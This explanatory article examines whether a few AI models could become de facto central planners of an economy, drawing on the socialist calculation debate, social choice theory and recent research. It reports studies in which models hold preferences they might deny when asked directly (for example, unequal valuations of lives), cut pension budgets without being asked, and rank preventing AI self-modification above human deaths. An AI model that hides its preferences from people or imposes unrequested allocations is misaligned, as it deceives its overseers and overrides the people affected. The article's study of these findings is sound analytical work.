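# A Few AI Models as Central Planners of Finance, Logistics, Media and Policy

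## What the scenario is and how prices allocate resources now

AI central planning is a scenario in which a handful of AI models come to decide where an economy's capital, goods, attention and public money go. Today, people such as loan officers, freight brokers, editors, civil servants and shoppers make those decisions separately, and prices, competition and public argument keep them roughly in step. In the scenario, most of that work passes to a few foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and reused by many organisations for many tasks. A government might order the change, or it could happen without an order because thousands of organisations each find it sensible to follow the same advice.

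An invented case shows how that could happen. A canning firm in a small port town wants to renew its credit line. Its bank's loan officer runs the file through a foundation model, which forecasts high tin prices and thin margins, so the officer declines. The shipping line that serves the town plans its routes with an AI agent, a system built on such a model that can take actions, such as booking berths and cargo, as well as give answers. The agent works from much the same forecast and moves the weekly stop to another port. A news service ranks its stories with the same model as the bank, and the town's loss of its shipping route ranks near the bottom, so few people read about it. Officials at the ministry of industry use a model to draw up the list of regions that will get support, and canning towns come out low.

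The four organisations use two models between them, perhaps three. Nobody gave an order, and each could have decided otherwise. Their decisions are closer to one verdict counted four times than to the four independent verdicts the firm's owner sees. An allocator is whoever or whatever decides which use a scarce resource goes to, so this case has two or three allocators in practice, although it has four on paper. If the forecast was wrong, hardly anyone will find out, because the firm closes and the forecast seems to have come true.

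### How a price coordinates strangers

Tin is also the classic example of what prices do. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) imagined that somewhere in the world a new use for tin had been found, or a source of supply had been lost. Most users of tin don't need to know which happened, only that some of the tin they used to consume now earns more elsewhere and that they must use less.

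Suppose buyers take 100 tonnes of tin a day at $30,000 a tonne, and a mine supplying 5 of those tonnes floods. At the old price buyers still want 100 tonnes but sellers have only 95, so the buyers who can least do without tin offer more. At $31,000 a maker of pewter souvenirs switches to a zinc alloy and gives up 2 tonnes. At $33,000 a canner moves one product line to glass jars and gives up 3. Buyers now want 95 tonnes, so the price stops rising. (Scrap dealers would also sell more tin at the higher price, so it would rise less.) The users with the cheapest alternatives have given up the missing 5 tonnes, though nobody listed the users or their alternatives. Zinc and glass have also become a little scarcer, and people who never bought tin start to use less of them.

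A price signal, as economists call it, conveys information about scarcity to people who do not know its cause. Hayek compared the user of prices to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. He claimed that prices lead tens of thousands of people, whom months of investigation could not identify, to "move in the right direction", though he did not think their adjustments were perfect.

Prices leave out a great deal. They reflect what people can pay as well as what they need, so people in a poor district may badly need a clinic but have little effect on prices. Some things have no price at all, as Ludwig von Mises (1920) conceded in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the founding attack on planning without markets. He wrote that someone calculating whether a waterworks would be profitable can count the tourists it would drive away but not the beauty of the waterfall,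 even though that beauty might rightly determine whether the waterworks is built.

Plural institutions handle much of what prices miss. These are separate bodies, such as firms, courts, newspapers and parliaments, that can disagree and correct one another. They make contest, appeal and exit possible. A rival analyst can contest a forecast for tin by publishing a different one, and an opposition politician can make the minister explain the list of regions. On appeal, a court or an ombudsman can make the ministry decide again. The owner of the canning firm can exit by taking his file to a second bank, whose loan officer may also make mistakes, but probably different ones.

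All of this depends on the second body reaching its judgement differently from the first. If the second bank runs the same model, the owner gains nothing by leaving the first. Researchers use the term "model monoculture" for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike.

In Sahay's summary (*Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, 2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell sees AI as a social technology like markets and bureaucracies, each of which gives a "lossy" picture of a complex society, much as a compressed image file drops detail. On that view, models lose detail as prices do, and the practical worry is having only one picture, with nothing to compare it with. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi also reject the idea that artificial general intelligence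 promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

Acemoglu (2023), an economist at MIT, argues that concentrated power would remain a major concern even if AI could do the computing that markets do now. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI may raise productivity but also concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions, unless people reinforce the local foundations of those institutions.

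### Three forms of the scenario

Hayek defined central planning as "direction of the whole economic system according to one unified plan". Under such a plan, one decision-maker's instructions replace trades among many owners. The most familiar form of the scenario is a state that does this openly, using AI to work out the plan. The blog Conversable Economist quotes Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese retail company Alibaba, as expecting the planned economy to become "increasingly big" over three decades, because with enough data "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market". In the early 1970s, Chile tried to run its economy with computers from a control room in Santiago until Pinochet's coup ended the experiment, according to *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) by the Dutch pension investor APG.

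In another form, one company runs much of the economy. Hayek called monopoly the "halfway house" between planning and competition, and said few people like it when they see it. APG considers a single AI giant that controls a large share of production, information and decision-making while working closely with government, and asks how far that would be from central planning. Mises noted that state enterprises inside a market economy can keep sensible accounts because they buy and sell at prices set by other people's trades. A giant company could at first do the same, an advantage that a fully planned state lacks. But each supplier it absorbed would remove some of those trades, so its accounts would be based on fewer of them as it grew.

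In de facto planning, as in the canning town example, organisations stay legally separate but follow the same few models. This fits badly into Hayek's distinction between planning by one authority and planning by many separate persons, because many organisations own their assets, set their budgets and sign off on their decisions, but they rely on very few sources of judgement.

Plenty of influential tools are not planners, so the word needs a test. A few models count as planners only if all three of these conditions hold:

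- There are few independent models. Ten products built on one model count as one, and two models that give the same answers for the same reasons come close to counting as one.
- People or machines carry out the outputs by default. A human signature changes little if the person signs nearly everything.
- There is no practical way to leave. An organisation that wanted to decide for itself would lack the staff, the records or the rival supplier to do it at a bearable cost, and the people it decides about would have nowhere else to go.

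National weather services run only a handful of global forecasting models, but those models don't plan world shipping, because captains read the forecasts and decide for themselves. A hundred trading firms still make up a market if each executes the orders of its own, differently built model. A freight company that always follows its routing software is still an ordinary customer if it can replace that software over a weekend.

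All three conditions are matters of degree, and each form of the scenario would meet them differently. A state can meet them by law, and a company meets them by owning both the model and the warehouses. In de facto planning, they build up through thousands of small decisions made to save time. This form is the hardest to anticipate because nobody announces it.

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) wrote in June that the top few AI companies were very close in capabilities, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another, and that ChatGPT and Claude were "fairly interchangeable". Interchangeable models are easy to leave, which counts against the condition about leaving. But they may also be so alike that leaving changes little, in which case there are fewer independent models than brands. Cotra also expects people to rely increasingly on AI to check other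 AI. Developers already use it to find and patch the software flaws that AI uncovers, and auditors may need it to catch AI-driven fraud. If the auditor's model resembles the one under audit, human review would limit default execution less than it appears to.

### The calculation debate

In the socialist calculation debate between the two world wars, economists argued over whether a planner could do what prices do.

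Mises opened the debate over socialist planning in 1920. He accepted that people in a socialist state would still trade consumer goods, perhaps five cigarettes for a cigar, and that they could use money to do it. But the state would own every machine, mine and power station, and because nobody would trade these, they would have no prices. The planners could see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and could decide whether they preferred the wine to 500 hectolitres of oil, but they could not work out the cheapest way to make either. To choose between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine, they would have to compare different amounts of steel, labour, land and time, and without prices they would have no common unit in which to add them up.

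Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, answered Mises in 1936 with a scheme that kept prices but dropped private owners. A Central Planning Board posts a price for every input. It instructs managers to keep costs as low as possible and to produce up to the point where one more unit costs exactly its price. The Board then corrects shortages and gluts by changing each price p by k × [D(p) − S(p)], where D(p) is the amount people want at that price, S(p) is the amount on offer, and k is a small positive number. It stops when the two amounts are equal. Lange also saw advantages over a real market, including that income would be distributed more equally and investment would not swing with passing opinion.

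Hayek's 1945 essay shifted the debate to the problem that nobody ever has all the data. If somebody did, he agreed, the problem of finding the best use of resources would be "purely one of logic". Much of what matters is knowledge of time and place: a shipper knows which steamers are leaving half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine stands idle. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot fully put it into words. Statistics reach a central office only after someone has lumped unlike things together, which removes the detail the decision depended on. Hayek concluded that decisions have to stay with the "man on the spot", and that prices give him the little he needs to know about everyone else.

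Three decades after his original scheme, Lange wrote that an electronic computer could solve the equations that Hayek and others had called unsolvable in practice, and that "we shall obtain the solution in less than a second". He now saw the market as an old and rather bad calculating machine, slow and prone to cycles. His point about cycles was fair, because real markets sometimes fail to settle, though his own 1936 scheme had assumed that trial and error would. He also argued that today's prices are a poor guide to long-term investment, because investment changes the conditions that set them. To guide such investment, he wanted planners to choose an objective function, the formula for what a plan tries to maximize, and to compute shadow prices, which measure how much one more unit of a resource would add to it. He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer.

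None of this answers Hayek's 1945 argument, which questioned who could write down the equations that Lange explained how to solve. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela make this their main objection to newer proposals as well, in a 2023 article on "technosocialism" discussed by Conversable Economist. They argue that such proposals eliminate the problem by assuming perfect knowledge and a static world. The collapse of the Soviet economies is less conclusive than people often suppose, because those economies combined missing prices with one-party rule and poor incentives, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the failure.

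### The argument returns in 2026

New computers have revived hopes for central planning before. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts how Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, which alarmed the US government enough that the CIA set up a task force. The latest revival came in August 2026, when Martin Sandbu, the European economics commentator of the *Financial Times*, argued that AI overturns the old objection to planning. The International Network for Democratic Economic Planning's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) reprints a passage in which he complains that nearly everyone expects AI to bring a more intense capitalism. He writes that AI could instead be the "handmaid" of a planned economy that was never remotely realistic "until now".

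In a passage his critics quote, Sandbu argues that AI can collect prices and quantities from vast numbers of transactions. He also sees the promise of "transcending price information altogether", by predicting who wants what, and who can make it at what cost, better than prices could summarise. He points to the algorithms that already guess people's tastes with uncanny success. This claim is stronger than Lange's because it covers the data as well as the arithmetic.

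The finance economist Craig Pirrong replied in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. He argues that a model might predict which car he would buy from his income and past purchases, but would do much worse at predicting how he weighs leisure against earnings, which is private and can change from day to day. Production is harder still because machines break, people find better ways to use them, and most of what workers learn by doing never gets written down. Firms spend heavily on accounting systems and pay schemes to draw such information out of their own employees and still struggle, so he sees no reason it would be easy for a model.

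Pirrong's argument that AI is "bound by history", meaning the data in its training, is weak because AI agents can read live stock levels and sensor feeds. His best argument is that central planning would remove the prices a planner needs to learn from. Sandbu's planner gathers information from transactions, but if AI allocates the resources, "those transactions will never occur". A planner could try to get round this by asking for bids. Pirrong describes the American electricity markets, where a central operator collects offers from generators and bids from buyers, and a program works out which generators should run, sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes. Although the computing is central, it still relies on knowledge from separate owners, who lose money if they bid badly.

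APG raises a different objection, that much of the relevant information does not exist yet. Nobody was asking for an iPhone in 2006, and Apple found out how many people wanted one by selling it. The AI industry is also divided on the question. DBx (2026), on the blog Cafe Hayek, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which the AI company Thinking Machines cites Hayek and says that gathering knowledge for a centralised intelligence "faces the same challenge" as central planning did. On the left, the writer Evgeny Morozov thinks the dispute is outdated. The announcement of his October lecture, STICERD's *Socialism after AI* (2026), describes a shift from calculation to creativity and experimentation, and says AI sharpens this shift by enclosing "the infrastructures of knowledge, culture, judgment and imagination".

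Sandbu and Pirrong both argue about a planner that replaces the market. De facto planning keeps the market, so Pirrong's point about vanishing transactions does not directly apply. The canning firm still buys tin at a market price. But that price used to combine the guesses of many buyers who disagreed about the future. If most of them now take their forecast from one model, the price largely reflects that forecast, and the model will look right to anyone who checks it against the market.

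## Choosing what the plan should achieve

A planner needs an objective function before it can calculate the best plan. Lange's shadow prices, for instance, can't be calculated until somebody has chosen the plan's goal. Even with every fact about the economy, a planner would have to decide whether a clinic is worth more than a mile of road.

### What markets use instead

Nobody chooses a goal for a market as a whole. Each good goes to whoever offers the most for it. Economists call the most a person would give up for something their willingness to pay. Suppose a pharmacy has one dose of a medicine left. A retired teacher with $200 in savings needs it to stay out of hospital and offers $150. A wealthy traveller wants it in case he falls ill on his trip and offers $400, so he gets it. Critics reject willingness to pay as a measure of social value because it gives people weight in proportion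 to their wealth.

Defenders of markets usually claim only that free exchange leads to Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Both equal and very unequal divisions of goods can meet that standard, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. The defence also assumes that people's purchases show what is good for them. As Edward Parson argues in *Max* (2020), a thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy, this is plainly false in many cases, such as when people buy addictive drugs or later regret not saving for retirement. He points out that these assumptions let defenders of markets avoid comparing one person's welfare with another's. A planner meant to improve on the market's distribution has to make such comparisons.

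### Why a vote may not settle it

Voting at least gives everyone equal weight. Suppose a port town can afford one project, and three residents rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | Harbour | Housing |
| Ben | Harbour | Housing | Clinic |
| Carla | Housing | Clinic | Harbour |

Ana and Carla prefer the clinic to the harbour. Ana and Ben prefer the harbour to housing. Ben and Carla prefer housing to the clinic. Each project therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the town votes on two projects first and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the project.

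The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without cycles. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
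- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The theorem holds however much computing power a planner has, but there are several ways to relax its conditions. If everyone has a favourite tax rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it, majority voting works and the middle voter's favourite wins. A points system, with two points for a first choice and one for a second, always produces a ranking, but adding an option with no chance of winning can change which of the others comes first.

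The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. A planner could instead add up how strongly people feel, which would matter if Ana is desperate for a clinic and the others hardly care. It would need a scale for comparing Ana's desperation with Ben's mild annoyance. Money is one such scale, but if Ben owns the shipping line, he can outbid the other two together, and the town gets a harbour. So a planner can have a consistent objective, but somebody has to judge how much each person's gains count.

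### What unlimited computing leaves undecided

Parson gives his imaginary planner, Max, unlimited computing power and asks which problems remain. Max still has to gather its data, and people still work and choose what to buy.

Under what Parson calls Quantity Max, the AI sends every firm its supplies and a quota for its output, as Soviet planners did. Parson rejects this because managers would still have information that Max lacked, and could cut quality or divert supplies. Price Max sets prices and lets firms decide what to make, but it would have to gather much of the information that markets already produce, and would end up with similar prices. Parson prefers Pigovian Max, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing harm to third parties. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, and Max adds a tax or subsidy for the effects on everyone else. This would probably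 make fossil fuels more expensive and education cheaper.

Parson thinks Max might manage without an explicit formula for social welfare if it only corrected such side effects and curbed monopoly profits. It would need one if it treated poor buyers differently from rich ones. He suggests four numbers could roughly define the formula: how much to favour the worse-off, how much to discount the future, how much to avoid risk, and how to weigh material consumption against things like a clean environment. A legislature or a jury of randomly chosen citizens could set them. Personal AI assistants would estimate what is good for each individual and pass on only what Max needs.

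Those numbers would strongly affect the plan. One common formula weights an extra dollar by 1/yᵉ, where y is the recipient's income and e measures aversion to inequality. If e is 0, every dollar counts the same. If e is 1, a dollar for someone earning $10,000 counts ten times as much as a dollar for someone earning $100,000, and if e is 2 it counts a hundred times as much. The discount rate matters as much. Preventing $1 million of flood damage 50 years from now is worth about $608,000 today at 1% a year, but only about $87,000 at 5%. A $300,000 sea wall that would prevent this damage is therefore worth building at 1% but not at 5%.

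Majority votes on packages of four numbers can also cycle, as the votes on the port projects did, because some citizens would accept more inequality in return for cleaner air and others the reverse. If citizens voted on the discount rate alone, they could probably settle on the middle voter's favourite.

Parson worries more about capture. Anyone who could tilt Max's objective even slightly would gain more than by lobbying in any single market, and the change might go unnoticed because Max seems neutral. Limiting the political choice to a few broad numbers leaves less room for favours. But Parson admits that interested parties would try to influence the many technical steps between those numbers and the tax on a particular product. He advises readers to be sceptical of his suggestion that defining the objective may be easier than people assume.

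### Benanav and Morozov

The economic historian Aaron Benanav wants planners to weigh several goals openly instead of reducing them to one. In two essays in the *New Left Review*, he proposes Investment Boards that would weigh efficiency against ecology, care and free time when deciding what to fund. A separate Free Sector would let people develop ideas and movements "without needing to justify themselves in advance". Priorities would change as people argued and saw the results of earlier decisions.

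In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov objects that Benanav has people form their values in one place and boards apply them in another. He imagines a board requiring AI systems to be fair, private, energy-efficient and good for well-being. The systems might balance these goals and still feel as if someone had designed them "over our heads". He thinks people often discover what they value by making and using things, and that Benanav's essays don't explain how those discoveries would reach the boards. He also expects efficiency to outweigh other values in the end, because Benanav's firms must keep within budgets and would have to turn care and sustainability into figures that accountants can track.

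Benanav replies that Morozov has misread him. He says that societies revise their values as they act and face the consequences, and that his framework exists to organise conflict over investment.

Morozov also borrows an argument from the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, who wrote in 1991 that a market economy "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything". They argued that even an all-knowing and benevolent planner could not aim at things that nobody has imagined yet. This is a strong objection to an AI with a fixed objective, which would keep pursuing what people wanted last year, but a weaker one to boards that can change their minds.

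A town with money for one project still has to choose this year, and Morozov's reply doesn't say how. Benanav offers a procedure, but if efficiency, ecology and care each rank three projects differently, the criteria can produce the same cycle as Ana, Ben and Carla. Scoring all the goals on a common scale would prevent that, but Benanav calls them "incommensurable", meaning that no such scale exists. The board members would have to argue and then vote, and the order of the votes could decide the result.

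### When the aim is the danger

Writing for Project Syndicate in 2023, Acemoglu used the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s to show that good calculation is not enough. In his account, better computers would not have prevented the famine, because Stalin already had sufficient information and used it to take as much grain as possible from the region, for political reasons and possibly to devastate Ukraine.

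Historians dispute part of this. In *The Years of Hunger* (2004), R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft concluded that Stalin did not set out to cause the famine, and blamed much of it on mistaken policies. Soviet officials also overestimated the 1932 harvest, so better information might have saved some lives. But the leadership kept taking grain after receiving reports of hunger, which supports Acemoglu's main point.

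The same point applies to a state that uses AI to run an openly planned economy. A model that forecast harvests accurately would also have helped Stalin's officials find hidden grain. But Stalin needed many thousands of people to carry out his orders, and some of them could deliberately work slowly. AI agents could replace such people, which would remove a check on bad aims unless the models themselves refused to carry out such orders.

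There is slight evidence that models might resist working toward a harmful goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) gave seven models writing and translation tasks, and sometimes told them that the best entry would win funding for a harmful cause. The models sometimes refused. When they did the work, judges preferred it to work done with no cause attached in only 40.5% of comparisons. But slightly worse work on these tasks doesn't show that a model acting as a central planner would refuse to seize grain.

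Acemoglu's example fits de facto planning less well, because no dictator chooses the aim. The options the models tend to choose may then determine the aim.

### The values models bring with them

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure those habits. They showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and made each model say which it preferred. They then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that this formula matched the models' answers as closely as possible:

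P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two values into a probability. Equal values give 50%, and a large gap gives nearly 100%.

The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, and more capable models had more similar values. When researchers worked out how many lives in one country a model would trade for lives in another, they found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life at roughly ten American lives, although it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

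Later work casts doubt on such precise figures. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of preferences held up well, but for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across these settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death there when writing a school essay, but it did so for no region when writing news. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether one stable scale in dollars could account for models' judgements, and found that the judgements were not consistent with each other.

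Zhou and Ackerman doubt that the preferences motivate models at all. They also found orderly choices, but models did no better work for a prize they had ranked highly than for one they had ranked low. Urging them to try hard did improve the work. The lack of response to prizes is some comfort to people who fear that models are pursuing secret goals, but it matters less for planning, because a model that funds a harbour instead of a clinic directs the money there whether or not its preferences motivate it.

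Tests in which models divide things up are closer to a planner's job. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, had four models split the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. Pensions take 40% to 45% of such spending in Europe, but the models gave them about 15% on average, while housing got around four times its real share. A planner's budget can reasonably differ from today's, especially since the prompts mentioned housing shortages. But many pensions are promises to people who have already retired, and the models cut their share by almost two-thirds without being asked to.

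What models favour also depends on the task. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 20 models, now at least a generation old, assigned work to simulated workers. Most gave far more to the most productive workers. On a score that multiplied equality by efficiency, the best model got 30.1, while a simple rule of giving the next task to whoever had received the fewest got 36.5. The models divided the work more equally when the prompt included threats and temptations.

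Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 medical cases and found that, without being prompted to, the models favoured dividing resources equally over giving priority to the patients in greatest need. Their choices also depended on who was described as deciding. In OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. An AI model wrote the cases, so some of these patterns may come from how it wrote them.

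More capable models don't reliably come closer to human views. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models and 150 people whether they would accept various shares of a pirate treasure. The models applied stricter standards of fairness than the people. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, matched people's answers 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places most leading models near a socially approved extreme of human values.

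If nobody sets the plan's objective, much of it will come from training and from whoever writes the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues propose retraining models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. In their experiment, this reduced political bias even in situations the training had not covered, but the citizens were simulations based on US census data. A real assembly would still have to decide who gets a seat and how to combine the members' rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies to combining those rankings as well.

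## Gathering the knowledge that prices now carry

Once somebody has chosen an objective, a planner needs to know what people have, what they can do and what they want. When tin reached $33,000 a tonne, a canner moved one product line to glass jars and gave up 3 tonnes of tin. Suppose the factory's manager knew that a glass-filling machine stood idle two days a week. Her foreman knew how fast he could run it before thick soup cracked the jars, though he couldn't have written down how he judged this. Both had some idea whether customers would accept a heavier jar.

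The idle machine is a dispersed fact, the foreman's skill is tacit knowledge, and the customers' patience is a preference. The market did not collect any of this knowledge. The manager saw the price of tin and ordered less, and the sellers learned only that the order was smaller. A planner that replaces the price has to gather this knowledge centrally or find a way to do without it.

### Facts and know-how

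Facts are the easiest part of this knowledge to collect. Hayek's shipper had an advantage because few others knew which steamers were leaving half empty. Booking systems now record that, and a model with access to enough of them could follow every ship at once. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) stresses that such facts often change too quickly for a central office to use, but live data feeds make this less of a problem. They help less with facts that nobody has recorded, or that a firm would rather keep from its rivals.

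In Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*, the economist Lynne Kiesling objects that "knowledge is not data". The real cost of filling jars on the idle machine is whatever else the manager could have done with it, which depends on how she judges the alternatives. Data appear only after the manager has acted. Kiesling concludes that AI can't perform economic calculation without human input. That may well be true, but a planner could ask people for it, so a lot depends on how much it would have to ask and how often.

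Asking the foreman would reveal little of what he knows. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote of skills like his that "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished relational tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and dealing with others, from bodily skill and from knowledge that a group holds collectively. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing what AI assistants learn from the staff they work with, says that an AI system's memory could capture only relational knowledge, and at best traces of it. This may be too pessimistic about bodily skill, since self-driving cars have learned to drive, a skill that Polanyi thought no amount of theory could replace.

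Models can also put into words some of what experts leave unsaid. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) randomly assigned novice tutors different guidelines, some of which language models had written by drawing out experts' tacit knowledge. Each novice then replied to five conversations that ended in a student's mistake, and the researchers compared how useful and caring the replies were. The paper concludes that models can explain experts better than the experts can themselves. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) cites work by Cho and colleagues to the same effect, but points out that this work leaves open what form the extracted knowledge should take. Tutoring by text is also a favourable case, because a transcript contains nearly everything that passed between tutor and student, whereas no transcript records how a foreman listens to his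 machine.

A planner would also have to keep its know-how up to date. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm whose AI tools learn from its senior staff. As products and regulations change, some of the recorded know-how stops applying, and only senior staff who are still working can renew it. If the firm let them go and a fifth of its tasks changed every year, only about a third of the record would still apply after five years. Training replacements would be slow, because novices acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside experts, as *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains. So a planner would probably have to keep people working locally, if only to learn from them.

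### Who should decide once knowledge can travel

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) take the opposite view of where this leads in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, arguing that AI is turning local knowledge into something a firm can copy and move. It makes old records searchable, learns know-how from traces such as transcripts and vehicle data, and finds patterns that nobody could list by hand, such as signs of fraud. They then use a mathematical model to examine who should own a firm's assets when local knowledge can be copied and moved.

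The firm has a headquarters and some local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Each café belongs either to headquarters or to its manager. Everyone then decides how much effort to put in, for instance to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so people base it on what they expect to receive when the firm divides its proceeds. A manager who owns her café can expect more, because she could leave the firm and still earn something.

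The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party receives the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of arrival. Headquarters and two managers, who can work together only through headquarters, can arrive in six orders. In three of them, a given manager arrives before headquarters, so she adds only what she could earn alone. In one, she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, and in two she arrives last and completes the firm.

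Two numbers describe the business:

- The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together. It is at least 1.
- Local autonomy, α, is the share of her effort's usual product that a manager could get on her own, in a café she owned. It runs from 0 to 1.

Let v be what a little extra effort produces when a manager works with headquarters and only her own café. What she earns from completing the whole firm is the same under both arrangements, so it drops out. The rest of her reward is λv/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and v/6 + αv/2 if the managers do. Headquarters itself always has more reason to invest when it is the owner. Central ownership therefore produces more whenever

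λ > 1 + 3α

This is Proposition 1. If α is 0.3, for example, coordination has to multiply the product of a manager's effort by more than 1.9.

Proposition 2 adds Hayek's problem. A café is now worthless without its manager's local knowledge, and she can't hand that knowledge over. If headquarters owns both cafés but has only one manager, it can run only one café, so λ drops out of the manager's reward. She gets v/6 as an employee and v/6 plus her fallback as an owner, while headquarters' reward is the same either way. The managers should then own the cafés, however valuable coordination might be. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, Proposition 1 applies again.

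Proposition 3 covers a firm with N similar managers whose headquarters can process information about only K cafés at a time. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With ten cafés, the threshold for λ looks like this:

| | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| α = 0.9 | 10.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |

In the first row, coordination must multiply what effort produces by 6.8 if headquarters can keep track of only two cafés. If AI lets it keep track of all ten, a gain of about 40% is enough. Part of this fall comes from assuming that a manager earns nothing from her work with headquarters when it can't keep track of her café. A real head office would more likely let that café carry on with last month's plan, so 6.8 is probably too high.

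Central ownership is better above the threshold, but it may also be better below it, for instance if headquarters' own investment matters much more than the managers'. A firm should therefore not necessarily wait until 1.4 to centralise. Nobody has measured λ or α for a real chain. The paper's evidence is that American industries have become more concentrated, especially where firms spend heavily on information technology, but much of that happened before foundation models existed.

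The model is also about firms. Like the state enterprises Mises described, a café chain can add up its surplus in money because it buys and sells at market prices. A planner for the whole economy would have no such prices, and the model includes no way for the planner to measure the surplus it is trying to increase.

### Forces that keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why decisions might stay dispersed. People may remain better at reading faces, handling objects and dealing with rare cases with little data, and unusual tastes are hard to predict. Even if machines made every decision, messages would take time to travel, and a local AI agent might need authority to handle events that no contract covers. Local decisions may also work better in turbulent periods. Merger control, privacy law and professional licences can keep decisions dispersed, and people may prefer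 a human judge or pilot.

They expect exceptions to cover less and less of the economy as AI improves. That seems plausible for exceptions that depend on what machines can't yet do. Exceptions that come from laws or preferences are different, because better AI isn't a reason to repeal merger control, for example.

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local operators. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge belongs to headquarters staff who understand marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual often already describes the local work. A café owner with a good AI model could forecast demand and manage stock without a head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility, but think central control still works better where coordination matters most.

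In their terms, Goldfarb's café owner has a higher α. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 lifts the threshold from 1.4 to 2.1 even when headquarters can process all ten cafés. Goldfarb also points to online marketplaces such as Shopify, which provide payments and logistics while thousands of sellers make their own decisions. If cafés can coordinate like that, common ownership adds less, so λ is lower. He expects AI to spread widely, as the internet did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of the firm.

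Goldfarb's argument is good against a single giant company, but it does less to rule out de facto planning. Ten thousand café owners who forecast demand with the same model are legally independent, but they may all order too much milk in the same week. Goldfarb says competition between several models would limit AI developers' power, but it would prevent such shared errors only if the models made different mistakes.

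### Simulating what people want

To learn preferences, a planner has to predict what people would do in situations that haven't happened yet. Researchers have tried to do this with digital twins, language models that imitate a particular person using information about them.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test. The researchers built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared 1,784 of those people with their twins on 164 new measures, covering subjects from luxury goods to job applications. They scored accuracy by how close the two answers were, so a twin that answered 6 on a seven-point scale when its human answered 5 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts, such as age and income, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and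 0.629 for random answers.

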